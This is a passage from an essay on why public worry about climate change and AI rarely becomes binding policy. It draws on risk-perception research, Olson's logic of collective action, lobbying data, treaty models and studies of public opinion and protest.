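where $V_t$ is the impression after year $t$, $x_t$ is what happened that year and $\alpha$ is the weight on the latest event. Suppose a flood that does 100 units of damage hits a town one year in a hundred, so that the true average is 1 unit a year, and let $\alpha$ be 0.2. Someone who has never seen the flood has an impression of 0. In the year it strikes, her impression jumps to 20. Ten dry years bring it down to about 2, and after the fourteenth it is below the true average, where it stays until the next flood. So she worries too little for most of her life and far too much for a few years.

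The card results don't fully fit Weber's view of climate change. Seeing the odds made people more careful about a rare loss, yet she expects statistics about warming to leave them unmoved. A likely reason is that the card players had to choose on the spot, while someone reading a climate report doesn't. People also ignore some rare losses completely. Weber's example is homeowners who fail to buy subsidised flood insurance. *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1985) discusses insurance experiments on the same puzzle. In such experiments, people were more willing to insure against a likely small loss than an unlikely large one.

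The availability heuristic, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1973, works much like recency. People judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. K is more often the third letter of an English word than the first, but Tversky and Kahneman's participants thought the opposite because words beginning with K are easier to recall. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to AI. Web searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through years of warnings about extinction and rose in late August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. The timing is suggestive, but searches measure attention and don't show whether anyone's estimate of the danger changed.

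### Living through extreme weather

If experience alarms people more than description does, fires and heatwaves should turn concern into urgency. In a 2012 study, Patrick Egan and Megan Mullin matched Americans' poll answers with their local weather. For each 3.1°F that the past week was warmer than normal, people were one percentage point more likely to say there was solid evidence of global warming, but the effect soon wore off.

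*Wildfire Exposure Increases Pro-Environment Voting within Democratic but Not Republican Areas* (Hazlett and Mildenberger, 2020) has better evidence on behaviour because it uses votes. It compares Californian neighbourhoods at different distances from recent fires. Support for costly climate-related ballot measures was 5 to 6 percentage points higher within 5 km of a fire, but the effect was close to zero beyond 15 km and in Republican areas. A disaster seems to affect only the people near it, and to push them further in a direction they already favoured.

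Australia may be an example of a longer-lasting effect. The share of Australians who were "very concerned" about climate change rose from 24% in 2018 to 42% in 2022. In UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023), the psychologist Ben Newell considers a link to the bushfires of 2019–20 almost certain. Smoke from the fires covered the populous south-east, so many more people experienced them than experience a typical disaster. But a national trend cannot separate the effect of the fires from that of everything else that happened in those four years.

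### Is there a limit to worry?

Weber also popularised the idea that people have a finite pool of worry, so more worry about one danger means less about others. Her main evidence came from a decision experiment with Argentine farmers. They rated four worries from 0 to 10, first in a scenario with an ordinary season and then in one with a forecast of unfavourable La Niña weather. Worry about the climate rose in the second scenario, while worry about politics fell, although nothing political had changed. Farmers who worried more about politics also tended to worry less about the climate, with correlations of about −0.5 in both scenarios.

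The pandemic allowed a much larger test. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) used surveys, news and Twitter to track attention and worry in the United States, Italy and China. As attention to and worry about COVID-19 increased, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. If anything, the two worries rose together. Weber co-authored the paper, which makes its evidence against her own hypothesis more convincing.

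British evidence is similar. In *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020. They found little sign that climate concern had diminished, and respondents considered climate change a bigger threat than the virus. Tweets about climate change did become less fearful and angry as COVID-19 deaths rose, but people choose what to post, so the change may reflect attention more than feeling.

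The same seems to hold for AI. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, analysed a Pew survey of 5,255 US adults and found that those who worried more about AI also saw speeding, drunk driving and other road hazards as more serious. Some people worry more than others in general, which may hide a small trade-off between worries within each person. Experiments avoid this problem. In one reported by the University of Zurich in 2025, people warned about AI catastrophe stayed as alert to AI's present harms as before.

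If people's attention is limited but their worry is not, that would help explain why a recession can lead them to stop naming climate in answer to Gallup's open question, even though they are as concerned about it as before.

People may also limit how many things they do about a worry. Weber found that in the early 1990s, farmers who were concerned about global warming typically changed their production, changed how they priced crops or lobbied the government, but hardly any did more than one of these. She calls this single action bias, and suggests that the first step relieves the worry and so removes the reason for a second. Among the Argentine farmers, those who could store grain were less likely to irrigate or to have crop insurance. This is weaker evidence for the bias than it seems, because a farmer with a full grain store needs insurance less. If the bias carries over to politics,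 a person who has changed her light bulbs or signed a petition may feel that she has dealt with climate change.

### Distance and delay

The Harvard psychologist Daniel Gilbert suggested in a 2006 newspaper essay that four features of a threat alarm people: someone intends the harm, it offends their moral sense, it is imminent, and it arrives suddenly. Terrorism has all four, and climate change, in his view, has none. Gilbert was not reporting an experiment. The hole in the ozone layer also developed gradually and nobody intended it, yet governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol.

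Researchers have tested the third feature, imminence, the most. *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, 2023) reviewed 27 opinion polls from places including China, the United States and the European Union, and found that most people already thought climate change was happening now and nearby. Almost half of Americans thought it was already occurring in 1997. People who saw it as distant did not reliably do less about it, and in some studies they supported more action. These findings contradict many campaign guides, which assume that people see climate change as happening far away, to others, in the future, and recommend bringing it closer with local examples. Weber gave similar advice in 2006. The review also examined 30 studies that tried to make climate change feel closer. According to Grist, an environmental news site, more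 than 80% of them found no evidence that it worked.

People can nonetheless believe that a danger has arrived and expect to escape it themselves. More Americans worry about climate change than expect it to threaten their own way of life. The Italian workers likewise thought they were less at risk online than others of the same age and expertise. However, the information technology staff were more optimistic than the other workers and also reported more precautions, so their optimism did not go with carelessness.

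Delay also has an explanation that doesn't depend on how near a danger feels. An economist would normally expect a person to discount future costs and benefits by the same proportion for each year of waiting. Experiments find that people discount very steeply between now and next year, and much less between two years that are both in the future. A common formula for this is hyperbolic discounting,

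$$V = \frac{A}{1+kt}$$

where $A$ is the size of the cost or benefit, $t$ is the delay and $k$ is a measure of impatience. Suppose that insulating a house costs 6 and saves 10 a year later, and that $k$ is 1 per year. If the owner has to pay today, the saving is worth $10/2 = 5$ to her and the cost is 6, so she doesn't do it. If she considers doing the same work in five years, the cost is worth $6/6 = 1$ and the saving $10/7 \approx 1.4$, so she decides that she will. Five years later the figures are 6 and 5 again. She accepted the case for insulation all along and meant to act on it, and she will keep putting it off.

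Weber thinks hyperbolic discounting mostly restates the behaviour, and she looks for the explanation in how people think. People picture immediate costs concretely but think of distant benefits in the abstract. They also tend to think first of reasons to have something now, which makes it harder to come up with reasons to wait. When she and her colleagues prompted people to list the reasons for waiting first, people's impatience fell drastically. The difference in concreteness might explain some of the appeal of laws with a distant start date, since voters can approve them while the costs are still abstract.

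Exponential growth bias could make people wait even when they intend to act in time. A quantity that doubles every year is only at half the danger level one year before reaching it, and people tend to expect much more warning. In 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked participants to extend exponentially growing series of numbers, and it was not unusual for two thirds of them to give estimates below a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth beforehand didn't help. In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast found that Americans imagined coronavirus cases growing in a straight line, and that correcting this increased support for social distancing.

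Global temperatures have risen fairly steadily for decades rather than doubling every few years, so this bias explains little about climate. It may explain more about AI. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that forecasts in which AI systems speed up their own improvement feel unrealistic to people who cannot picture compounding. They support this with general research on the bias, so its effect on people's views of AI remains an inference.

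### Fear without a usable action

Trippenbach and colleagues also blame fear. They draw on terror management theory, which holds that people reminded of death become defensive and cling to the views they already have. On this account, a warning that everybody will die is likely to catch people's attention and then lose it. The theory is less secure than it once seemed. A group of laboratories repeated one of its classic experiments in *Many Labs 4* (2022) and found little sign of the effect.

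Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, from 1992, explains more specifically when fear fails to prompt action. A person who receives a warning first judges how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect her. *Question Order Effects in Multidimensional Risk Perception Measurement* points out that Witte treats these judgments as beliefs, separate from the feeling of fear. If the threat seems small, the person ignores the message. If it seems large, she becomes afraid and asks whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether she could carry it out (self-efficacy). If she answers yes to both, she deals with the danger. Otherwise she deals with the fear, by avoiding the subject, denying the threat or dismissing the person who raised it. For example, a smoker who believes that cigarettes will kill her and that she can't quit might throw away a leaflet about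 the dangers of smoking.

Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole looked for this reaction to climate change in *"Fear Won't Do It"* (2009). In small British studies, participants said pictures of disaster caught their attention, but these pictures tended to leave them feeling powerless. Images connected with their homes and daily lives made them feel more able to do something. The studies recorded how people felt about the images, not what they did afterwards.

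Larger reviews have found more support for using fear. Witte and Mike Allen pooled earlier experiments in 2000 and found that strong warnings changed behaviour most when they came with a convincing action, and provoked the most defensiveness when they didn't. Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 127 papers in *Appealing to Fear* (2015) and found that frightening messages had a modest positive effect on average, and a larger one when they told people what to do. They found no circumstances in which fear reliably backfired. Most of this research concerns health, where the action is usually something one person can finish, such as getting a vaccination. Nobody can stop climate change or regulate AI alone, so warnings about either will often lack the convincing action that makes them most effective.

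*Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, a 2024 study of more than 59,000 people in 63 countries, shows how much the difficulty of an action matters. The study, the largest experiment on climate messages, compared 11 ways of encouraging people to act. Average belief in climate change was 85.7% and support for climate policies was 72.2%, but willingness to share climate information on social media was 56.9%. A message designed to provoke negative emotions raised sharing by about 12%, the biggest gain in the study. Making climate change feel closer raised belief the most, but only by 2.3%. None of the 11 approaches got people to do more of a tedious task that paid for trees, and several got them to do less. Fear seems to persuade people to share a warning much more easily than to do tedious work.

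### What people think others will do

People may believe action is pointless because they underestimate how many others are willing to act. *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (2024), by Andre, Boneva and colleagues, reports a survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. In it, 69% said they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, but on average respondents guessed that only 43 of 100 other people in their country would. In all 125 countries, people underestimated the willingness of others. The survey also found that 89% wanted their government to do more, and 86% thought people in their country should try to fight global warming.

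Americans make the same mistake about worry. *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, based on about 6,000 people, found that they guessed on average that 43% of the country worries about climate change, when 66% did. Their average guesses about support for major climate policies ranged from 37% to 43%, although at least two thirds of the country supported each one. Depending on the question, 79% to 88% of people guessed too low. Many answers clustered at 50% and 25%, so some people were probably rounding, but that doesn't explain why they guessed low, since 75% is just as round and would have been closer.

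Psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for a widely shared mistake about what others think. It could suppress action in the way Witte's model describes, because someone who expects few others to join will doubt that her own effort can work. Respondents who thought others were willing to pay were more willing themselves, but the causation may run the other way, since people often assume that others resemble them. Respondents also probably overstated their willingness to give up 1% of income, since the interviewer collected no money. The 43% they guessed for others may therefore be closer to actual behaviour than the 69% who said they would pay.

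A simple remedy is to tell people how many of their fellow citizens hold pro-climate views. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* tested this in 11 countries. People in every country underestimated the number, by between about 8 percentage points in Indonesia and 21 in Brazil. Hearing the true figure made them very slightly more willing to express their own opinion and had little effect on anything else.

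## Who organises when harms are spread thinly?

A woman who worries about climate change may see no point in joining a campaign, even after learning that two thirds of the country worries too. If a climate law passes, she will benefit whether or not she helped, and her letter to Congress will almost certainly not decide the vote. A coal company has more to lose and a better chance of affecting the result. Climate change is a diffuse harm, meaning its damage is spread over many people, places or years, so each person bears a small or uncertain part. A limit on emissions imposes a concentrated cost, which falls heavily on a few firms or workers and gives them a strong reason to fight the limit.

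### Olson's logic of collective action

The economist Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that people who share an interest won't necessarily organise to pursue it, even if they are all rational and agree on the goal. Political scientists in the 1950s had commonly assumed that they would. Collective goods benefit the whole group once anyone has obtained them, so each member has a reason to free ride. A tariff on imported steel, for example, helps every American steelmaker, including those that gave nothing to the campaign for it.

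Write $V$ for the value of the good to the whole group, $F_i$ for the fraction of it that goes to member $i$, and $C$ for the cost of obtaining it. Member $i$ will pay for the good alone only if

$$F_i V > C$$

A steelmaker with half the market may pass this test. One consumer among millions almost never will, because her fraction is so small.

Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member would gain enough from a shared good to make providing it alone worthwhile. Such a group will probably get some of that good, though usually less than would be best for it, and its largest member tends to contribute more than a fair share. In an "intermediate" group, no member would gain that much, but the members are few enough to notice who isn't contributing, so they may strike a deal. A "latent" group is so large that nobody notices whether any one person contributes. It also takes the most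 work to organise, because somebody has to find the members and bargain with them.

A latent group acts only if its members get a selective incentive, Olson's term for a reward or penalty that depends on whether they contribute. His example was the American Medical Association. All doctors gained from its lobbying, but it offered its members journals, educational conventions and help against malpractice suits. Doctors joined partly for these benefits, and Olson thought the association's political power was a by-product of them.

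The same reasoning explains why industries lobby so much. Of 1,247 organisations in a congressional index of lobbies from the late 1940s, 825 represented business. Among 421 trade associations in metal products, 153 had fewer than 20 members. Single industries obtained tariffs and tax loopholes, but business as a whole, which Olson considered a latent group, failed to stop progressive taxation or the growth of welfare. His theory therefore implies that an industry has its greatest advantage on narrow questions that few other people are following.

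### A rule that helps more people than it hurts

Suppose a proposed rule would cost ten firms $100 million each and save 100 million people $30 each. The firms would lose $1 billion and the public would gain $3 billion, so society would be $2 billion better off.

Now suppose that a $20 million lobbying campaign would raise the chance of defeating the rule by 30 percentage points. That is worth 0.3 × $100 million, or $30 million, to each firm, so a single firm would pay for the whole campaign even if the other nine gave nothing. A member of the public who spends an hour writing to Congress might, on a generous guess, raise the rule's chance of passing by one in a million, which is worth $30 divided by a million, or three thousandths of a cent, to her. It isn't worth her time even to find out what the rule says. The public could outspend the firms by giving a dollar each, which would raise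 $100 million, but no one would gain enough from her own dollar to justify giving it.

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson generalised this kind of comparison by sorting policies into four kinds of politics, according to whether their costs and benefits are concentrated or spread thinly. DeLong (1982) explained the four kinds in *Models of Regulation*, a review of the book. The examples here come from Stanford University's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*.

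| | Benefits concentrated | Benefits spread thinly |
|---|---|---|
| Costs concentrated | Interest group politics (telecommunications) | Entrepreneurial politics (closing loopholes) |
| Costs spread thinly | Client politics (rivers and harbours) | Majoritarian politics (welfare increases) |

The invented rule belongs under entrepreneurial politics, as do many proposed rules on advanced AI, whose developers are few, rich and already spending heavily on elections. Olson's theory suggests that such rules should hardly ever pass. Wilson credits those that do to a political entrepreneur, such as a senator or a campaigner, who uses a scandal or crisis to stir up the public, puts the industry on the defensive and ties the proposal to values that nearly everyone shares. His examples include the car safety and pollution laws of the 1960s and 1970s. No senator voted with the carmakers in 1970, even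 though they were few and had a great deal to lose.

A limit on carbon dioxide is a harder case than the invented rule. Many of the people it would help live abroad or aren't born yet, so they don't vote in American elections. Consumers also notice higher fuel prices, so the costs of a carbon tax are both concentrated and widespread. The subsidies in the Inflation Reduction Act were closer to client politics, which may be why they could pass when carbon limits could not. However, the companies that received them could not prevent the later cuts.

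DeLong also reports an objection from the legal scholar Peter Schuck, who asked what happens in the common situation where nobody knows how the costs and benefits will be distributed. Wilson's table has no cell for that situation, which may describe AI better than any of the four it includes. People who can't tell whether a rule would protect or eliminate their jobs have no clear side to join.

### What companies spent on climate lobbying

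In *The climate lobby*, Brulle (2018) searched federal lobbying reports for terms such as "global warming", "Kyoto" and "cap and trade", and used each sector's share of the 64,162 relevant reports to estimate its spending. Estimated spending from 2000 to 2016 totalled more than $2 billion in 2016 dollars, or 3.9% of all federal lobbying. Electric utilities spent the most, $554 million, followed by fossil fuel companies with $370 million and transportation with $252 million. Environmental organisations accounted for 3% of the climate lobbying total. The industries that produce or burn fossil fuels, together with general business associations, outspent environmental groups and renewable energy companies combined by about ten to one.

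The timing shows what the money was responding to:

| Congress | Climate lobbying ($ million) | Climate bills introduced |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–02 | 58.1 | 64 |
| 2003–04 | 57.7 | 80 |
| 2005–06 | 92.5 | 100 |
| 2007–08 | 442.8 | 124 |
| 2009–10 | 715.5 | 248 |
| 2011–12 | 315.3 | 114 |
| 2013–14 | 228.9 | 234 |
| 2015–16 | 153.8 | 92 |

Spending on climate lobbying peaked in 2009 at $362 million, over 9% of all federal lobbying spending, when a bill to cap emissions had a real chance of passing. In 2013–14 members introduced almost as many climate bills as in 2009–10, but the House and the president were on opposite sides, so most of the bills were symbolic and spending fell. Companies evidently spent more on lobbying when a law might pass.

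The ten-to-one ratio does not measure opposition, because Brulle counted money by industry and could not tell which side each dollar supported. Other researchers he cites found that utilities with a lot of natural gas lobbied for the 2009 bill while coal-burning utilities lobbied against it, and that the companies with the lowest and the highest emissions both spent more than those in between. Olson would expect this pattern, since the firms with most to gain or lose spent the most. Some companies joined one coalition that supported climate legislation and another that opposed it. The political scientist Jacob Grumbach regards this as a hedge, in which a company that prefers no law still wants a say in the one it might get. Brulle's figures also leave out advertising, grassroots campaigns and public relations, which across all issues cost about as much as direct lobbying.

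The figures also don't show that lobbying decided the result. In the year spending peaked, the cap-and-trade bill passed the House by 219 votes to 212, according to Drexel University's *Fossil Fuel Industries*, before failing in the Senate. Brulle cites research by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues on 98 issues, which found that the side with more resources had few consistent advantages, while the side defending the status quo had a very large one. Opponents of climate law have this advantage, which spending totals don't measure. They win whenever Congress does nothing, so they need to persuade fewer people than supporters do.

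### Carbon interests in both parties

Besides lobbying, industries can influence policy through political parties. In *Carbon Captured* (2020), the political scientist Matto Mildenberger compared climate politics in Norway, Australia and the United States. He found that business associations represent carbon-intensive industries in parties of the right, while unions in mining and heavy industry represent them in parties of the left. Because of this "double representation", opponents of climate policy keep their influence when the government changes, and the laws that do pass tend to shift costs onto consumers or exempt heavy industry. Norway, for example, began taxing carbon dioxide in 1991 but spared many of its industrial emitters.

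Double representation helps explain why the Senate voted unanimously in 1997 for a resolution against a Kyoto-style treaty, which party division cannot explain. The mineworkers' union campaigned against the treaty, and Byrd, the Democrat who sponsored the resolution, came from a coal state.

Opponents can also weaken a law after it has passed. In *Short Circuiting Policy* (2020), the political scientist Leah Stokes studied clean energy laws in Texas, Kansas, Arizona and Ohio. She argues that legislators and lobbyists often can't foresee what a new law will do, which she calls the fog of enactment. This offers an explanation for the point Schuck raised as an objection. Utilities may let a renewable energy requirement through because they underestimate it. Once they see what it costs them, they return to weaken it, and by then most of the public has stopped paying attention.

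Ohio is the starkest of her cases. Its legislature adopted a renewable energy standard almost unanimously in 2008, froze it in 2014 and cut it back in 2019, in a law that also made electricity customers subsidise two nuclear plants and two coal plants. The utility FirstEnergy had channelled about $60 million to a group controlled by the speaker of the state House. The company admitted its part in the bribery scheme in 2021, and a jury convicted the former speaker in 2023. Few lobbying campaigns involve bribery, and four states are too few to show how often laws are weakened or repealed. But the cases suggest that a binding commitment needs organised defenders for years after it passes.

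### Do countries free ride?

Economists have long applied Olson's reasoning to countries. Scott Barrett, who has modelled environmental treaties since the 1990s, starts from the fact that no world government can enforce them, so countries must find it worthwhile to join and stay.

A simplified version of his model has ten equal countries. Each can cut its emissions at a cost of 4, and every cut brings a benefit of 1 to each of the ten. The world gains 10 from a cut that costs 4, but a country acting alone gains 1 and pays 4, so it does nothing. If some countries sign a treaty, they do whatever is best for the signatories together. Four signatories would each gain 4 and pay 4, so they have no reason to cut. Five would each gain 5 and pay 4, so they go ahead. A sixth country would gain a net 6 − 4 = 2 by joining, but it already gets 5 by staying out. The treaty therefore stops at five members,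 who each gain a net 1, while the outsiders each gain 5. If all ten had cut, every country would have gained a net 6.

Barrett concludes that a treaty which has to enforce itself will generally either attract few countries or ask for little more than they would have done anyway. Kyoto seems to fit the first outcome and Paris the second. He thinks the Montreal Protocol avoided both partly by restricting trade with countries that stayed out.

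In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argued that there is only weak evidence that free riding is the main obstacle to climate policy. If it were, they reasoned, governments would match their efforts to those of other countries and do little until a treaty dealt with free riders. They found that governments adopted climate policies regardless of what others did, with or without such a treaty. The European Union, for example, carried on with the Kyoto Protocol after the United States rejected it. They think the main conflict is within each country, between those who would gain from climate policy and those who would pay for it.

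Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, replied that standard models of collective action don't make either prediction, so the test says nothing about free riding. A simple model shows why. Suppose country $i$ chooses a cut $a_i$ that costs it $\tfrac{c}{2}a_i^2$, and gains $b$ for every unit that anyone in the world cuts. Its best choice is

$$a_i = \frac{b}{c}$$

whatever the other countries do. With ten equal countries, the cut that would be best for all of them together is ten times as large. So every country acts without a treaty, none reciprocates, and all of them are free riding. Aklin and Mildenberger (2023), in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*, answered that the evidence was still missing. Kennard and Schnakenberg seem right about the logic, but their defence has a price. A model that is compatible with both matching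 and not matching other countries is hard to test by watching what governments do.

Surveys are another way to test the free-riding explanation. Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz reported in 2014 that there was little enthusiasm in 26 countries for cutting emissions only if others did, though many people supported sanctions against polluters. Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, in *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, ran three experiments in ten major emitting countries. They found that a government's unconditional pledge raised support for ambitious policy abroad, but a pledge to act if others act, the obvious remedy for free riding, did not. The response to unconditional pledges suggests that people aren't indifferent to other countries' efforts.

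The two explanations are hard to separate. The 1997 Senate resolution objected both to free riding by developing countries and to costs at home, and a senator from a coal state had reason to object to free riding as a way of preventing those costs. Free riding probably explains why the world's total effort falls so far short, but it explains much less about when particular countries act. Australia introduced a carbon price in 2012 and repealed it in 2014 after a change of government, though its share of the benefits from a stable climate can't have changed much in those two years.

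### Why there was no mass movement

Domestic conflict over climate was lopsided partly because so few people took part on one side. In a 2017 article, the Stanford sociologist Doug McAdam asked why an issue with so much public support had produced so little grassroots activism in the United States. He used three conditions that scholars of social movements generally think help a movement emerge.

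The first is political opportunity. Climate change became widely known just as Congress was becoming gridlocked, so people had little hope that pressure would work. McAdam also blames oil companies, whose campaigns downplayed the threat and worsened the gridlock, according to The Stanford Daily's *Sociology professor sheds light on reasons for lack of grassroots climate change* (2017).

Movements also need what McAdam calls mobilizing structures, the groups and networks through which people start to act together. The United States had more than 400 climate organisations, but most were run from the top and preferred lobbying and public education to disruption. McAdam said in a Stanford News interview, *Stanford sociologist attempts to explain puzzling lack of grassroots climate change activism* (2017), that they had had virtually no impact on federal environmental policy. That is too harsh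 if it includes the courts, since states and environmental groups won the 2007 ruling that greenhouse gases are air pollutants.

The last condition is framing, or how people come to see an issue as a wrong that they can do something about. Climate change is hard to frame because many people place its effects far in the future, and because no part of the population "owns" it as African Americans, in McAdam's example, own the issue of police violence. The first reason is hard to reconcile with polls showing that most people think climate change has already begun. The second seems stronger, and it is close to Olson's argument, since a harm that falls on everybody gives no existing community a special reason to respond.

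McAdam thought the situation could change. He saw President Trump's decision to leave the Paris Agreement as a chance to mobilise people who were already angry, and in a later essay he described a "rising tide" of climate activism. In *From Demand to Policies and Outcomes*, McAdam and the political scientists Konisky and Urpelainen acknowledge that researchers have done too little work on why support for climate policy so rarely becomes sustained mobilisation. Campaigners on AI describe similar obstacles. *Where is the AI safety movement?*, published by Waging Nonviolence in 2025, cited fragmented grievances and too little money.

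### Where Olson's theory falls short

Taken literally, Olson's theory can hardly explain the Sierra Club, let alone the civil rights movement. Econlib notes that he didn't say collective action would fail, only that organisers must give people some incentive to join. Environmental groups do offer selective benefits, such as the calendar of nature photographs that Philanthropy Daily mentions. But few people can have joined for the calendar alone, and those who did would probably not protest.

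Patrons are a more important exception. A foundation or rich donor can pay to organise a latent group whose members would not have paid themselves. The Ford Foundation helped fund the Natural Resources Defense Council when it started in 1970, and the political scientist Jack Walker found in the early 1980s that most citizens' groups in Washington had received outside money at their founding. But patrons have their own preferences, and a group that depends on a few large grants can survive without many active members. That may be one reason so many climate organisations were good at lawsuits and reports but poor at turning out crowds.

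Many people also contribute because they think it right. Olson conceded in a footnote that his theory was "not particularly useful" for studying religious and philanthropic organisations, which environmental campaigns often resemble more than they resemble cartels. In laboratory games, players who can keep their money or put it into a shared pot typically contribute about half at first, then less and less as they see others holding back. This suggests that many people will contribute if they expect others to, and that campaigns lose support when people underestimate how willing others are.

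Moral motives also change how a group's size affects its ability to organise. The sociologists Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell pointed out in 1988 that a bigger group is more likely to contain enough unusually committed people to do the work for everyone else. If one in a thousand of the 100 million people in the invented example cared enough to give $200 a year, they would raise $20 million, as much as the firm's lobbying campaign cost, even if the other 99.9 million kept free riding. On this view, a campaign depends more on organising a small minority than on making the majority worry.

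Wealth may weaken that minority. Malthouse (2026), in *The private solution trap in collective action problems across 34 nations*, points out that people facing a shared problem can often buy protection for themselves instead of contributing or free riding. A family that can afford air conditioning, a higher sea wall or a house further inland has less reason to campaign, and is often the kind of family that could have given money and time.

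Finally, a harm that is spread thinly on average can still be concentrated in one place. In the late 1970s, residents of Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, discovered that their homes stood beside a chemical dump. They organised, and Congress passed a law on abandoned waste dumps in 1980. Neighbours of proposed data centres have formed similar groups. Yet local danger produces a movement less often than famous cases suggest. McAdam's *What Do We Know About Movement Emergence and Success?* describes his and Hilary Boudet's study of 20 American communities where companies had proposed risky energy projects. They chose the communities by risk, not by whether anyone had protested, so they could also count the places where no movement formed. Only one community produced an opposition movement, which was short-lived, and 24 of the 28 protests they recorded took place there.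 In almost a third of the communities, people came to see the project as a source of jobs.

McAdam concludes that a threat matters when people interpret it together, usually in a group that already exists. His example is the Montgomery bus boycott of 1955, when Black ministers told their congregations that staying off the buses was part of their Christian duty. A congregation is small enough for members to notice who is missing, so it works like one of Olson's intermediate groups inside a very large latent group. The boycott's organisers could rely on trust that the churches had built over generations.

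## Do public attention and protest change policy?

Black residents of Montgomery boycotted the buses for more than a year, and in December 1956 the city had to end segregated seating. But federal judges ordered the change in a lawsuit that four Black women had brought, so historians can argue about how much the boycott itself achieved. The effect of most protests is similarly hard to determine, because a big march and a new law may both result from a change in public feeling that would have produced the law anyway.

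Campaigners who want binding commitments usually assume that officials do what most people want when the public is paying attention, and that protest is a good way to get that attention. The evidence for these assumptions is better than it was twenty years ago, but much of it concerns votes and opinions, and little of it concerns laws.

### Does attention make governments follow opinion?

In 2003 the sociologist Paul Burstein reviewed the published research and found that public opinion affected policy in about three quarters of the tests, and that in at least a third of cases the effect was large enough to matter. The effect was stronger on issues that the public considered important, and it remained when researchers allowed for interest groups, parties and elites.

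These figures are probably too high. Pollsters mostly ask about issues already in the news, and researchers can only study issues that have polls, so the research leaves out thousands of decisions the public never heard of. Burstein warned in the review that the findings could not be generalised very far, and argued in a 2006 article that this kind of selection had inflated the estimates.

Climate policy in the American states offers a narrower test, because the states differ in both their laws and how much their residents care. Bromley-Trujillo and Poe (2018), in *The importance of salience*, separated how serious people think a problem is from how much attention they give it, or its salience. They found that salience made states more likely to adopt climate policies. But states where people care about the environment differ in other ways too. They tend to have more Democrats and less coal,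 for example, and statistical controls remove only the differences that are measured.

### The public as thermostat

Policy also affects opinion. In a 1995 article, Wlezien compared the public to a thermostat, which calls for heat when the room is too cold and stops when it is warm enough. In a simplified version of his model,

$$R_t = P^*_t - P_t \qquad\text{and}\qquad P_{t+1} = P_t + \gamma R_t$$

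where $P^*_t$ is how much of a policy the public wants in year $t$, $P_t$ is how much it has, and $R_t$ is roughly what a poll measures when it asks whether the government should do more or less. The number $\gamma$ says how far officials go towards closing the gap each year. It should be higher on salient issues, because officials then expect voters to notice.

Suppose the public wants pollution rules with a strictness of 60 and the current rules have a strictness of 40. If the issue is salient and $\gamma$ is 0.5, officials raise the strictness to 50 within a year. If it is obscure and $\gamma$ is 0.1, they raise it to 42. In the salient case, the gap falls from 20 to 10, so polls will show less demand for stricter rules even though the public still wants 60.

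Soroka and Wlezien, in *Degrees of Democracy* (2010), applied the model to public spending in the United States, Britain and Canada, and found that spending and opinion adjusted to each other in all three countries, mostly in the more prominent policy areas. They also cite research on why officials would respond. As politics has become a career, politicians have grown more interested in keeping voters happy, and polls have made it easier to know what voters want.

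Under the thermostat model, some of the fall in support for environmental spending in the 1970s may have come from people who thought the new laws had dealt with much of the problem. The fall also fits Downs's account of discouraged or bored voters. The thermostat model might help explain why Gallup's measure of worry about climate change reached its record in 2020 and came close to it in 2026, since the federal government was repealing climate rules in both years. But worry isn't the same as wanting more policy, and two readings are a weak test of the model.

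If the model is right, campaigners should be careful about accepting a weak law while public demand is high. The law will satisfy some of that demand, so the campaign may have less support when it later seeks a stronger one.

### Who decides when few people are watching

In 2014, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page reached a much gloomier conclusion about the influence of ordinary voters. They took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed changes in federal policy and checked whether each change happened within four years. They also estimated the views of people with a middle income and of people richer than 90% of the country, and recorded which major interest groups were for and against each change. On its own, middle-income opinion seemed to have a sizeable effect. In a model with all three, its coefficient was 0.03, against 0.76 for affluent opinion and 0.56 for interest groups.

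The result is less decisive than it sounds. Middle-income and affluent Americans wanted the same thing on most questions, so their separate effects are hard to estimate, and the model explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes. Three political scientists, including Soroka and Wlezien, reanalyzed the data in 2017 and found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 questions. On those, the outcome matched what the affluent wanted 53% of the time and what the middle wanted 47%.

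Gilens and Page also found that even when about 80% of the public favoured a policy change, it happened only 43% of the time. Polls showing 80% support for a climate or AI regulation are therefore a poor guide to whether governments will adopt it.

Neither Gilens and Page nor their critics show what happens when an issue moves from obscurity into the headlines. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied that change in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011). His main subject was the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, which matter a great deal to company managers but which most voters never think about. Politicians got little credit for mastering these rules, so they left them to expert working groups, where managers knew more than anyone else. Journalists relied on the same managers to explain the rules. Managers therefore usually got the rules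 they wanted. Culpepper argued that they lose much of this advantage when the public starts paying attention, as it did with executive pay, because politicians then expect to win votes by opposing them. Four countries and one field of law are a small sample, but the argument fits Olson's point that an industry is strongest on narrow questions.

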